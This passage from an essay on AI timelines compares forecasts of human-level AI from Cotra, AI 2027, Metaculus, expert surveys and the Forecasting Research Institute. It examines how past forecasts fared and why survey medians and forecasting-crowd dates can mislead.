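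Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, has explored the second possibility. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues rely more on the first possibility. One of their methods gives 2027 even though it assumes that the recent pace will not increase further, because they think AI already has much of the judgement that research requires.

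The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks both the measured pace and the forecasts are too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

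Naam's evidence is closer to paid work than a benchmark score is, so it is more relevant to most definitions of human-level AI. But it covers only a few months and includes little or nothing from Anthropic, the company METR investigated, so Anthropic could be speeding up while OpenAI's systems improve more slowly at real tasks. To test this, researchers would need the same measure of real work from both companies.

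### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few forecasts of human-level AI have reached their dates, so forecasters' track record is mostly on smaller milestones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how it worked. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

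One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But later forecasts have missed in the same direction. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so AI had made 84% of the expected progress with more than seven months of the year left.

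Mathematics may have produced an even larger surprise. In 2025 the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, carries a $1 million prize. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) counts the machine-verified proof of November 2026 among the results that AI helped to produce within ten days. Inc. Russia reports that a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of successful technical checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not yet recognised the proof.

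If it does, the 60% forecast was not exactly wrong, since the event will have happened before 2040. But 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the experts gave about 81%, while another quarter gave only 30%. Spread the same way, those are about 10% and 2% a year. The event is therefore between four and five times as likely to happen this early under the higher forecast as under the lower one, and the experts who gave the higher forecast would then deserve more trust on similar questions.

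Forecasters who expected very rapid progress have also made mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. By November they thought AI was speeding up research sooner than in the scenario. They had expected too much progress in 2025 and then too little in 2026, which suggests that even specialists who revise their forecasts every few months can miss a change of pace.

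### Why the Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus's date for weakly general AI has sometimes moved later while AI was improving. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, the median forecast was around 2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028, although benchmark scores had risen a lot in between. It has since moved to September 2027, and the date for the first general system has moved from October 2032 to November 2030.

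One reason for the delay is that the question still depends on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which better mathematics does not help. Developers also have little reason to work on the game just to settle a forecasting question.

Another reason is that a forecast's median moves later as time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gives a 50% chance by the end of 2026 and a 75% chance by the end of 2029. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, only the later half of the forecast remains, and its midpoint is the end of 2029. The median has moved three years later, even though the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. A later date is evidence of slower progress only if it has moved by more than the passage of time alone would move it.

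### What surveys and forecasting crowds can show

Surveys are good evidence of what a group believes. They show that most AI researchers no longer think human-level AI is far off, and they can also show how much researchers disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which can be seen in a single median.

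Surveys are weaker evidence of when AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. But that check cannot detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents who are otherwise alike. More fundamentally, a researcher who knows how to train a model may have no special skill at predicting how machines will perform in every occupation decades from now.

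Forecasting crowds have the advantage that their members can update their forecasts at any time and that sites such as Metaculus score them on the results. However, a good record on elections or economic statistics may not carry over to a technology that is changing quickly, as the 2.3% forecast suggests. Nobody can yet be scored on distant questions either, such as a forecast for 2047.

Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one question asked panellists to predict the panel's future judgement, but the institute had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute then revised its report. Its AGI question also depends on the panel's future judgement, so if AI met the definition in 2035 but most panellists did not accept this until 2040, the correct answer would be 2040.

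The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect the next benchmark score to be higher than the panel predicts, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date earlier, because the institute defines AGI by performance in whole occupations, and AI has often done much better on benchmarks than on complete pieces of work. The case for an earlier date will be much stronger if the panel has also underestimated how quickly AI completes freelance projects or office work to a professional standard.
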